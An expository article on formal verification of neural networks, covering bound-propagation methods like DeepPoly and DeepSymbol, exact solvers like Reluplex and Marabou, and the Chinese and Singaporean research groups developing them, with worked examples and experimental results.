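# Neural network verification research in China and Singapore

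## The verification problem and the groups that work on it

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove mathematically how a neural network behaves on every input in a given set. Ordinary testing only counts errors on a finite sample of inputs. Verification became more urgent when researchers discovered that an imperceptible change to an image can make an accurate classifier give a different answer. Such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, are a concern wherever a neural network helps to steer a car, read a medical scan or keep two aircraft apart.

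Research groups in China and Singapore have worked on the problem since the late 2010s. Many of their members had spent years proving properties of ordinary software, and they applied techniques from that work to neural networks. The groups also built on a small set of basic methods from ETH Zurich, Stanford, Oxford and a few other Western universities.

### The formal problem

A trained network is a fixed function N. It takes a vector of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another vector, such as one score for each class. Layers of neurons lie between the input and the output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

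A verification problem adds two sets to the network: a set X of inputs and a set P of allowed outputs. The task is to decide whether

for every x in X, N(x) lies in P.

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, use this form for the yearly contest in which research teams compare their tools. Their leading example is local robustness, the property that a network's classification stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. Take an image x₀ that the network assigns to class t, and a distance ε. Then

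X = {x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i}

P = {y : yₜ > yⱼ for every other class j}.

The distance here is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel, so each pixel can shift by up to ε independently of the others. There are too many possible images to check one by one. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and even two permitted values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

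Other choices of X and P express properties besides robustness. One applies to ACAS Xu, a family of prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not rate a strong left or strong right turn as the worst available action.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property for every input in X. It can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside P), or "unknown" if its method was too coarse or it ran out of time. The competition borrows its labels from logic solvers, which search for a violation, so SAT means that a counterexample exists and UNSAT means that the property holds. An attack program that searches for adversarial examples can establish SAT by finding one. A failed attack doesn't establish UNSAT, because the program may have missed a counterexample.

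Soundness and completeness describe how far a verifier can be trusted. A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust, which is a nuisance for a safety engineer. An unsound verifier is far worse, because it may certify a network that is not robust.

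For general programs, no terminating verifier can be both sound and complete, because the underlying question is undecidable. ReLU networks are more tractable because they compute functions with finitely many linear pieces. A verifier could in principle examine the pieces one at a time, but there are too many for this to be practical. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody should expect a method that is fast on every instance. Practical verifiers therefore trade precision against time, and most of the research tries to improve that tradeoff.

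### Intervals and linear bounds

Interval analysis is the sound technique that needs the least computation. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. For the lower end of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each incoming value with a positive weight and the upper end of each incoming value with a negative weight. For the upper end it does the reverse. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. If the lower end of the range for class t's score exceeds the upper end of the range for every other class's score, the network is robust on X.

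The weakness of interval analysis is that a range doesn't record how a value depends on the inputs. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 1], and the network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂. Interval analysis puts y₁ in [0, 2] and y₂ in [−1, 1], and hence z in [−1, 3]. But z equals 2x₁, so it always lies in [0, 2]. The computed range is too wide because interval analysis treats y₁ and y₂ as if they could vary independently. Over many layers, this extra width accumulates until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

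DeepPoly, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), keeps part of the missing information. It gives each neuron numeric lower and upper bounds, as well as linear lower and upper bounds in terms of earlier neurons. A weighted sum is already linear, so both linear bounds equal the sum and no information is lost. The bounds are also exact for a ReLU whose input range [l, u] lies wholly on one side of zero, because the ReLU is linear over that range.

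All the imprecision comes from unstable neurons, whose input x may be positive or negative within X. There l < 0 < u, and the graph of y = max(0, x) has a bend in it. DeepPoly encloses the bend between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The graph has two natural lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Keeping both would give the tightest possible enclosure, a triangle, but the number of constraints could then grow very quickly as the analysis moved through the layers. DeepPoly therefore keeps only the bound that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. That area is ½u(u − l) with y ≥ 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) with y ≥ x, so DeepPoly chooses y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l, and y ≥ x otherwise.

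The verifier computes numeric ranges for later neurons by back-substitution. To find a neuron's lowest value, it takes that neuron's lower expression and replaces each earlier neuron in it with the earlier neuron's lower expression if the coefficient is positive, or its upper expression if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this back through the layers until only the inputs remain, then inserts the known input ranges. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used verifiers of its type.

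Singh and colleagues work through a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the second computes c = ReLU(a + b) and d = ReLU(a − b), and the outputs are p = c + d + 1 and q = d. They want to show that p always exceeds q. Intervals alone give p in [1, 7] and q in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so the result is "unknown".

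In DeepPoly, the input to a has range [−2, 2], which gives a ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, and likewise b ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and gives a + b ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, compared with 4 using intervals. The range of p shrinks to [1, 5.5] but still overlaps with that of q, so the proof bounds the difference p − q directly. Substitution cancels d and leaves p − q = c + 1. Since c is never negative, p exceeds q by at least 1 on the whole input square.

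Researchers in the United States developed nearly the same idea at about the same time. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presented CROWN, which also places a line above and a line below each activation and carries the bounds back to the input. The result is a single linear function w·x + c that lies below the output everywhere in X. Its minimum over a maximum-norm ball has a closed form, w·x₀ + c − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so no solver is needed. CROWN covered sigmoid, tanh and arctan as well as ReLU, and returned a certified bound for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Later researchers often write "DeepPoly/CROWN" as though it were one method, and for ReLU networks the difference rarely matters.

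### Exact solving

The alternative is to use a solver that makes no approximation. One family, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. The verifier encodes the input constraints, the network's equations and the negation of the property in such a formula. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

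The straightforward encoding of a ReLU is an either-or statement, which can leave 2ⁿ cases to examine for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford, designed Reluplex to put off as many of these case splits as possible. It extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving systems of linear constraints, and represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output. Reluplex starts from an assignment of values that may violate some bounds and some ReLUs, then repairs the violations one after another. Repairing one violation can cause another, so the process might run forever. When the same ReLU has needed repair too many times, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive.

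The trial used 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex proved, among other things, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier tools had handled networks about a tenth that size. Verification was still very slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, finding the smallest adversarial change for one input of a 300-neuron network took several hours.

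Mixed-integer programming takes a different route to the same end. Here the solver optimises over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, one extra variable δ, restricted to 0 or 1, records which side of the bend applies:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces y to be 0, and δ = 1 forces y to equal x, so the encoding is exact. A stable neuron needs no δ. Quick bounds and exact solving therefore work well together, since each neuron that the bounds show to be stable leaves the exact solver with one fewer binary variable. *SART* (2026), which China's National Natural Science Foundation supported, proposes a reformulation to reduce the number of binary variables.

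An exact, or complete, method can still certify a false property in practice, partly because computers do not calculate with real numbers. Singh and colleagues pointed out that Reluplex is unsound for the floating-point arithmetic that networks run in, whereas DeepPoly accounts for rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that general-purpose solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness.

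Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, partly addresses this by producing certificates. When it concludes that no counterexample exists, it can output a proof that a separate program checks (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). The proof is a tree of the cases the solver considered, with a short algebraic proof at each leaf. Only some of Marabou's features support this mode so far. Marabou 2.0 also shows how far the approximate and exact traditions have merged. By default, it runs a DeepPoly/CROWN analysis each time the solver reaches a new case and uses the resulting tighter bounds in its search.

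### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes that combination systematic. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, begin by adding the property to the network as extra layers, so that there is one output number, negative only when the property fails. The verifier then looks for the minimum of that number over X:

1. Compute a lower bound on the output over the current set of inputs. If it is positive, no counterexample can be there, and the verifier discards the set.
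2. Look for a concrete input with a negative output. If one turns up, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the set into smaller cases and put each through the same procedure.

The verifier can split the problem by halving the range of an input or by fixing the sign of one unstable neuron. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the second kind of split, with x ≥ 0 in one case and x < 0 in the other. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer needs the two lines that enclosed its bend. Once every neuron has a fixed sign, a solver can settle the remaining linear program exactly, so the procedure is complete. In the worst case, it still visits an exponential number of cases. Good bounds matter because they let the verifier discard large sets early.

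Bunel and colleagues observed that Reluplex and Planet, another SMT-based verifier from 2017, were both branch-and-bound methods. They differed in how they chose the next neuron to split and how tightly they bounded each case. The Oxford-led team recombined these parts and gained almost two orders of magnitude in speed. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes an important later improvement, which was to bound many cases at once on a graphics processor.

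### Techniques that came from software analysis

The general ideas above all come from decades of earlier work in which computer scientists proved properties of programs and circuits. Four techniques from that work recur often in the Chinese and Singaporean research.

Abstract interpretation replaces exact sets of values with simpler sets that contain them. Its inventors designed it for analysing programs, where an analyser might track only the range of each variable. The family of simpler sets is called the abstract domain. For example, the smallest box around the four points (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1) is [0, 2] × [0, 2], which is easy to store but also contains (0, 0), which is not one of them. A general polyhedron would fit more closely, but the computation needed to pass polyhedra through ReLUs grows exponentially in the worst case. Zonotopes, which are centrally symmetric polyhedra,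 and DeepPoly's domain fall between boxes and general polyhedra in both precision and computation.

Soundness rests on one condition. Write γ(a) for the set of concrete values that an abstract element a represents. For a layer f, the analysis needs an abstract counterpart f# such that

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every a.

If this holds at every layer, the final abstract element contains every output the network can produce. If that element lies inside P, the property is proved. If it doesn't, the property may still hold, because the only points outside P may be extra ones like (0, 0) above. This is called a false alarm in program analysis, and *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the method, traces such alarms to incomplete abstractions. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits the method's first application to neural networks to Gehr, Mirman and colleagues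 (2018), in *AI2*, also from ETH Zurich.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values. James King's 1976 paper *Symbolic execution and program testing* described EFFIGY, a system that did this for a simple programming language. Assignments are easy because the variable receives a formula over the input symbols. Conditional branches are harder because the analyser has to follow each path separately and collect the conditions that lead down it. A ReLU is such a branch ("if x is positive, return x, otherwise return 0"), so a network with n ReLUs resembles a loop-free program with up to 2ⁿ paths.

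Model checking examines the states a system can reach to determine whether its behaviour satisfies a specification, often one about time, such as "every request eventually receives a reply". Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France invented it independently in the early 1980s. It suits networks that process sequences. Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), define a temporal logic for recurrent networks, which feed earlier results back into later steps. The logic expresses conditions on the input sequence and the conditions the output sequence must then meet, up to a fixed length. Their tool passes polyhedra through the network step by step, enclosing each in a simpler one because the number of corners grows very quickly. It can check whether a property always holds or estimate by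 random sampling how often it does.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, was developed because real systems have far too many states to list. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) start from a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If the property holds in the simplified model, it holds in the real system. If the check produces a counterexample, the program tries it on the real system and reports it to the user if it is genuine. A spurious counterexample shows where the simplification was too crude, so the program splits one merged state into finer ones and checks again.

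Their example is a traffic light. If the simplified model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", it can step from "go" to "go" forever without returning to red, because green leads to yellow. A real light doesn't behave that way, and separating green from yellow removes the endless run. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, the method needed three refinements to find a subtle error.

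CEGAR is harder to apply to neural networks than to circuits because a circuit has discrete states to merge and split, whereas a network has thousands of continuous values, and researchers have to decide what counts as a simplified network. Marabou 2.0 uses the idea only for sigmoid and tanh, starting with rough linear constraints and adding more where a false solution appears.

### The groups

The table lists the main groups in China and Singapore, with the affiliations the researchers had when they published their verification work. Some researchers have since moved. Fu Song, for example, went from ShanghaiTech to the Institute of Software, and Xiaofei Xie went from Nanyang to Singapore Management University.

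| Institution | Leading researchers | Earlier speciality | Main line of network verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) | Lijun Zhang, Pengfei Yang, Bai Xue | Probabilistic model checking, hybrid systems | Symbolic propagation, refinement of DeepPoly, PAC guarantees (statistical guarantees from samples) |
| National University of Defense Technology | Ji Wang, Wan-Wei Liu, Liqian Chen | Abstract interpretation and model checking of software | Symbolic propagation, recurrent networks |
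| East China Normal University | Min Zhang | Formal specification, real-time systems | Linear bounds for sigmoid and tanh, neural controllers |
| ShanghaiTech University | Fu Song, Yedi Zhang | Model checking, program analysis for security | Quantized and binarized networks, which use low-precision numbers |
| Shenzhen University | Jiaxiang Liu, Zhiwu Xu | Program verification | CEGAR for ReLU networks |
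| Peking University | Liwei Wang, Bohang Zhang | Machine learning theory | Networks designed to be easy to certify |
| Tsinghua University | Minlie Huang, Zhouxing Shi | Natural language processing | Linear bounds for language models |
| Zhejiang University | Jingyi Wang | Model checking, software testing | Fairness, testing combined with verification |
| Singapore Management University (SMU) | Jun Sun | Model checking, symbolic execution | Fairness, repair, absence of backdoors |
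| National University of Singapore (NUS) | Prateek Saxena, Kuldeep Meel, Teodora Baluta | Software security, counting solutions of logical formulas | Estimating how often a property fails |
| Nanyang Technological University | Yang Liu, Xiaofei Xie | Model checking, software testing | Testing, state-machine models of recurrent networks |

Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua are exceptions to the general pattern because they came to the subject from machine learning. In Singapore, the common background is a model checker called PAT, which Jun Sun, Yang Liu and Jin Song Dong built together at NUS years before Sun and Liu led their own groups at other universities.

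The field is less divided than the eleven rows make it look, because researchers in different rows publish together. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which is about sharpening DeepPoly's results and appeared at a conference in 2021, has eight authors. Five worked at ISCAS, one at an allied institute in Guangzhou, one (Jingyi Wang) at Zhejiang and one (Jun Sun) at SMU. The 2019 paper on symbolic propagation had authors from ISCAS, the National University of Defense Technology and the University of Liverpool. Liang and colleagues' work on recurrent networks involved researchers from the defence university, ShanghaiTech and ISCAS.

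The collaborations also extend to Western tools. Min Zhang of East China Normal University is an author of Marabou 2.0, along with researchers from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

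## Tracking neurons as symbolic expressions

Symbolic propagation writes each neuron, where possible, as a linear expression in the inputs, which keeps the dependence on the inputs that interval analysis loses. Yang and colleagues presented a verifier built on this idea at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2019 and later named it DeepSymbol. They reasoned that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and that when the input set is small, most ReLUs act linearly too because their inputs stay on one side of zero.

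### The rules for each layer

The analysis keeps two records. One is an ordinary abstract element, such as a box or a zonotope, which supplies numeric ranges. The other is a table that gives each neuron a linear expression over a set of free variables. At the start, the only free variables are the network's inputs. The table then grows layer by layer:

1. At a weighted sum (an affine layer), the analysis replaces each earlier neuron with its expression and collects terms.
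2. At a ReLU of known sign, it keeps the expression if the input is never negative, and records 0 if the input is never positive.
3. At an unstable ReLU, no single linear expression equals the output. The analysis introduces a fresh free variable, with 0 as its lower bound and the numeric domain's upper bound as its upper bound.

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and two neurons, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ + 1. Both lie in [0, 2], so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. Suppose the next layer computes a − b. Intervals put the result in [−2, 2]. The expressions give

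a − b = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 2x₂ − 1,

which lies in [−1, 1], the exact range.

Suppose the network also has an unstable neuron, c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its input ranges over [−1, 1], so the analysis replaces c with a fresh variable s in [0, 1]. If the network outputs a − b + c, the expression is 2x₂ − 1 + s and the computed range is [−1, 2]. The true range is still [−1, 1], because an output of 2 would need x₂ = 1 and c = 1 together, but when x₂ = 1, x₁ − x₂ cannot be positive and c is 0. The computed range is too wide because s is not tied to the inputs, but it is still tighter than the [−2, 3] that intervals give.

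A fresh variable also preserves more information than a range alone, because every later use of c refers to the same s. If the next layer computes p = a + c and q = b + c, then s cancels in p − q and the range is again [−1, 1].

### Expressions on top of boxes and zonotopes

The numeric domain and the expressions improve each other. The domain's ranges show which ReLUs have inputs of known sign. When a neuron is always active, the analysis adds its linear equation to the abstract element as a constraint, much as a program analyser adds the condition of an "if" statement. The tighter element may then show that more ReLUs in later layers have inputs of known sign.

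Yang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected ReLU networks with a box of inputs, boxes with expressions are at least as precise as zonotopes without them. Zonotopes with expressions are no more precise than boxes with expressions in this setting, so a user may as well choose boxes, which need less computation. Zonotopes still help with max pooling, an operation that returns the largest of several values. For example, if x₁ = 2 + e₁ + e₂ and x₂ = 2 + e₁ − e₂, with e₁ and e₂ in [−1, 1], boxes with expressions put the larger of x₁ and x₂ in [0, 4], and zonotopes with expressions put it in [1, 4].

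The theorem covers the general-purpose zonotopes of Apron, a library of numeric domains. Those zonotopes also reduce an unstable ReLU to a plain range. The theorem does not cover DeepZ, a zonotope domain that researchers at ETH Zurich designed for neural networks.

### Joining paths instead of listing them

Symbolic propagation resembles symbolic execution but handles branches differently. Symbolic execution would follow two paths through the example network. On the path where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output a − b + c is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and on the other path it is 2x₂ − 1. Both expressions lie in [−1, 1], so the answer is exact. But the number of paths can double with each unstable neuron.

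DeepSymbol also considers both sides of a ReLU, but it joins them immediately, keeping an expression only if it is the same on both sides. For an unstable neuron, one side has the incoming expression and the other has 0, so the neuron becomes a free variable. For a neuron of known sign, one side is impossible, so the join keeps the expression from the other. The analysis therefore carries a single abstract state through the network, however many ReLUs there are. This makes it less precise, and a failed run only gives "unknown", whereas a violating path in symbolic execution comes with exact conditions that a solver can turn into a counterexample.

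The ETH Zurich verifier AI2 supports a compromise called a powerset domain, which keeps a limited number of cases separate. *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the DeepSymbol work, tested powersets of up to 32 elements. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, the best powerset narrowed the output ranges to 17.9% of the width that plain boxes gave, while single boxes with expressions narrowed them to 3.3%. The powersets also needed roughly 32 times the time and memory of their underlying domains, so keeping cases separate was not worthwhile on these networks.

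### What the experiments showed

The robustness tests used MNIST digits and a "brightness" input set, in which every pixel already within δ of full brightness may become brighter and all other pixels stay fixed. This set is much smaller than a maximum-norm ball of radius δ, so a proof for δ = 0.6 is a weaker result than it would be for the ball.

For one image, the 2019 experiments recorded the largest δ each method could verify, out of six values from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. They used the SMT-based verifier Planet as a slower but more precise reference. The running times appear to cover all six values together, since one exceeds the one-hour limit for a single run.

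| Network | Hidden neurons | Boxes alone | Zonotopes alone | Boxes with expressions | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 300 | 0.1 (16 s) | 0.3 (29 s) | 0.6 (38 s) | 0.6 (351 s) |
| 6 layers of 100 | 600 | none (29 s) | 0.2 (81 s) | 0.4 (90 s) | 0.6 (1,297 s) |
| 6 layers of 200 | 1,200 | none (63 s) | 0.1 (399 s) | 0.3 (323 s) | 0.3 (15,823 s) |
| 9 layers of 200 | 1,800 | none (112 s) | none (1,674 s) | 0.3 (643 s) | timeout |
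| Convolutional | 12,412 | none (2,341 s) | 0.2 (6,718 s) | 0.2 (5,125 s) | timeout |

Because a single image is weak evidence, the researchers measured output ranges for 1,000 images in the 2021 article, using their smallest network, which has 60 hidden neurons. Averaged over the six values of δ, the ranges from boxes with expressions were 11% as wide as those from plain boxes. The figure was about 28% for zonotopes and 7% for Planet.

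The advantage shrinks as the input set grows, because more neurons become unstable. On the network with nine layers of 200, the expressions helped determine the sign of 1,773 of the 1,800 ReLUs at δ = 0.1, compared with 770 for zonotopes. At δ = 0.6, the counts were 263 and 200, and the computed range for one output score was about −71,000 to 79,000, too wide to prove anything.

Memory was another limit. The 2021 experiments added a convolutional network with 89,572 hidden neurons, and both zonotope implementations ran out of memory on it on a 16 GB machine. Boxes with expressions verified δ = 0.3 on this network, with the whole set of runs taking about 29 hours. Memory still limits verifiers of this general type, although the shortage is now on the graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin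 (2026) note that standard implementations of CROWN must hold all their weight and relaxation matrices on one accelerator, and they use techniques from the training of large models to get around this.

### Feeding the bounds to an exact solver

Yang and colleagues gave DeepSymbol's ranges to Reluplex, an exact solver, to reduce the number of case splits it needed. They tested this on 25 robustness problems for one ACAS Xu network, covering five input points and five distances. Computing the ranges took less than a second per problem, and Reluplex's total time fell from 9.2 hours to 1.4 hours.

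The gain varied a great deal. For one point, the total time dropped from 8,451 seconds to 412, while two easy problems became slightly slower. More worryingly, for the fourth point at distance 0.05, Reluplex alone reported a counterexample, but with the extra ranges it reported that none existed. One of these answers must be wrong, and in the 2021 article the researchers suggest a floating-point error as the cause.

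### ReluVal, Neurify and DeepPoly

The idea of carrying expressions forward through a network came from Columbia University. In April 2018, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, which gives each neuron linear lower and upper bounds in terms of the inputs. That December, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), co-written by Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, described ReluVal's interval analysis as close to abstract interpretation with intervals. Huang also co-wrote the DeepSymbol paper, which explicitly extends ReluVal and reuses the neuron 2x + 3y with x in [4, 6] in its worked example.

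DeepSymbol extends the method in two ways. It works on top of any numeric domain, and it introduces a fresh variable where ReluVal falls back on constants. The earlier neurons p = a + c and q = b + c show the difference. ReluVal bounds c by the constants 0 and 1 and then treats its two uses as unrelated, so it puts p − q in [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1]. ReluVal makes up for this lost precision by halving the input ranges and trying again. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex in the Columbia tests. It works much less well for images with hundreds of pixels.

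The 2019 paper also called ReluVal's propagation unsound, but the discussion it cited in support named only other tools. The 2021 article does not repeat the claim.

A better treatment of unstable neurons already existed. In September 2018 the Columbia group released ReluVal's successor, Neurify, in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). Neurify encloses an unstable ReLU between two sloping lines, and DeepPoly, published in January 2019, uses the same upper line. In the example, that line gives c ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1), and hence

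a − b + c ≤ ½x₁ + 1½x₂ − ½ ≤ 1.5.

DeepSymbol's bound was 2. Its constant upper bound is never tighter than DeepPoly's sloping upper bound, but its lower bound of 0 is sometimes tighter than DeepPoly's y ≥ x.

DeepPoly also works backward, substituting from the neuron in question to the inputs. DeepSymbol can evaluate its expressions directly because they are already written in free variables. When the sign of every ReLU's input is known, both methods give the same exact answer.

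The 2019 paper builds on AI2 but does not cite DeepPoly, so the two teams probably worked independently. The 2021 article describes DeepPoly as more precise than zonotopes. By then, several of the same researchers were building directly on DeepPoly in their work on spurious regions.

### Lipschitz constants and PRODeep

The 2021 article added a second kind of bound. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's output can change:

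‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

with both distances Euclidean. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by a margin g at some input. Moving the input by a distance r can close the gap by at most √2·L·r, so the classification is safe for every r below g/(√2·L). The same constant gives a form of global robustness, which limits how far the outputs can differ for any two nearby inputs in a region.

The researchers computed L with semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices, following a method Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. The method needs limits on the slope of each activation function. For tanh the slope is between 0 and 1 in general, but DeepSymbol can find narrower limits for a small region. On a toy network with two tanh neurons, the narrower limits cut L from 2.303 to 1.122. On trained networks, the improvement was below 1% and the computation took several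 times as long.

The method's main advantage is speed, because the same constant L applies to every input. On networks with 20 to 50 hidden neurons, the tool computed L and checked 10,000 digits at twenty distances in under a minute. The method fails on larger networks. For one with 14 layers of 500 neurons, the best value of L was about 5 × 10¹², which makes the safe radius practically zero.

Lipschitz bounds were also less precise than DeepSymbol's. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, they certified maximum-norm distances of 0.0016 to 0.0024 for three images, compared with DeepSymbol's 0.004 to 0.008. The true gap may be wider, because the author manuscript contains a mistake in its formula for the maximum norm. The formula gains a factor of √m for m classes when it converts between norms on the output side, which is valid only if a change is spread evenly over all the outputs.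 For ten digits, this overstates the safe distance by a factor of about 2.2.

The methods run in PRODeep, a platform that Li, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper also titled *PRODeep*. The co-authors include researchers from ISCAS, Guangzhou, Liverpool and Saarland University in Germany. The platform is modular and supports constraint solving, abstract interpretation and optimisation, so a user can compare the three on one problem or pass results between them.

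### DEBAR: finding numerical bugs before training

Numerical bugs can also make networks fail. Dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero produces infinity or "not a number", which can ruin a training run after days of computation. In *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2020) set out to catch such bugs before training starts. They were from Peking University, the National University of Defense Technology and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Liqian Chen, a team member from the defence university, also worked on DeepSymbol.

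An untrained network has no fixed weights, so the tool DEBAR analyses the architecture with a range for each input and weight. It then checks whether the argument of each risky operation, such as a logarithm or a division, could take an unsafe value. The method comes directly from program analysis. DEBAR combines intervals with affine equalities, which are linear equations between variables. Michael Karr showed how to infer these equations for ordinary programs in 1976.

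The paper gives an example from code that draws rectangles. Each rectangle has a centre coordinate c in [−1, 1] and an offset o in [1, 2], with corners at c − o and c + o, and the program later divides by the area. Interval analysis treats the corners as unrelated, so it allows a width of zero and raises a false alarm. The equalities give a width of (c + o) − (c − o) = 2o, so the area lies in [4, 16] and the division is safe. DeepSymbol relies on the same cancellation.

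DeepSymbol tracks each neuron separately, but DEBAR analyzes architectures that may have hundreds of millions of weights. It therefore uses one variable for a whole block of array elements, and splits the block only when the program treats its parts differently. When the researchers tried one variable per element instead, the analysis timed out after 30 minutes on 33 of 57 architectures. With blocks, every architecture took less than three minutes.

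DEBAR found all the known bugs in nine test architectures without a false alarm. On 48 real architectures from TensorFlow's research collection, it issued 529 warnings, of which 299 were correct. The researchers confirmed 204 of these by triggering the error. One architecture accounted for 202 of the correct warnings, and one mistake can cause several warnings, so there were fewer than 299 distinct bugs.

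Across all 57 architectures, DEBAR classified 93.0% of the risky operations correctly, compared with 80.6% for intervals without equalities. Accuracy is a flattering measure here because most of the operations were in fact safe. On the real architectures, 43% of DEBAR's warnings were false. Many of these came from operations that select array elements by an index unknown before training, so DEBAR has to merge the ranges of every element that might be chosen. Four of DEBAR's authors continued the work in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

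## Refining an analysis that cannot decide

DeepPoly often returns "unknown" for a network that is robust. The user can then run an exact solver, which is slow, or refine the analysis using what DeepPoly has already computed. Groups in China and Singapore have worked on both options, some by shortening the exact search and others by tightening DeepPoly's bounds.

### Assuming that the property fails

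DeepSRGR, a 2021 tool by Yang and colleagues, refines DeepPoly's analysis in a way that resembles a proof by contradiction. It assumes that a counterexample exists and calculates where in the input set it would have to lie. If there is no such place, the property holds.

For a classifier, a counterexample needs some rival class j to score at least as high as the correct class t. DeepSRGR takes the rival classes one at a time:

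1. Run DeepPoly on the whole input set. If the lower bound on yₜ − yⱼ is above zero, class j can never win and needs no further work.
2. Otherwise, add the assumption yₜ − yⱼ ≤ 0 to DeepPoly's linear constraints. The points that satisfy all of them make up a region that may be spurious, meaning that it contains no real counterexample.
3. Use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value that each input and each unstable neuron can take in this region. If the constraints have no solution, the region is empty.
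4. If it isn't empty, run DeepPoly again with the narrower ranges. Some unstable neurons now have a known sign, and the rest get tighter enclosing lines.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the region is empty or the tool reaches its limit, which was five rounds in the main experiments.

The tool reports the network as robust only if it eliminates every rival class.

For example, suppose a single neuron computes y = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and the property to prove is x/2 − y < 0.25. The property holds because x/2 − y is never above zero. But DeepPoly uses the lower bound y ≥ 0, which only guarantees that x/2 − y is at most 0.5, so the proof fails.

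Now assume a violation, x/2 − y ≥ 0.25. Since y is at least 0, x/2 must be at least 0.25, and x must be at least 0.5. On [0.5, 1] the neuron is always active, so y = x and

x/2 − y = −x/2 ≤ −0.25.

This contradicts the assumption that the value is at least 0.25. The region is empty and the property holds.

DeepSRGR would finish this example even sooner. Its linear programs use both lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, instead of only one. With y ≥ x, the assumed violation also forces x ≤ −0.5, and no x satisfies both conditions.

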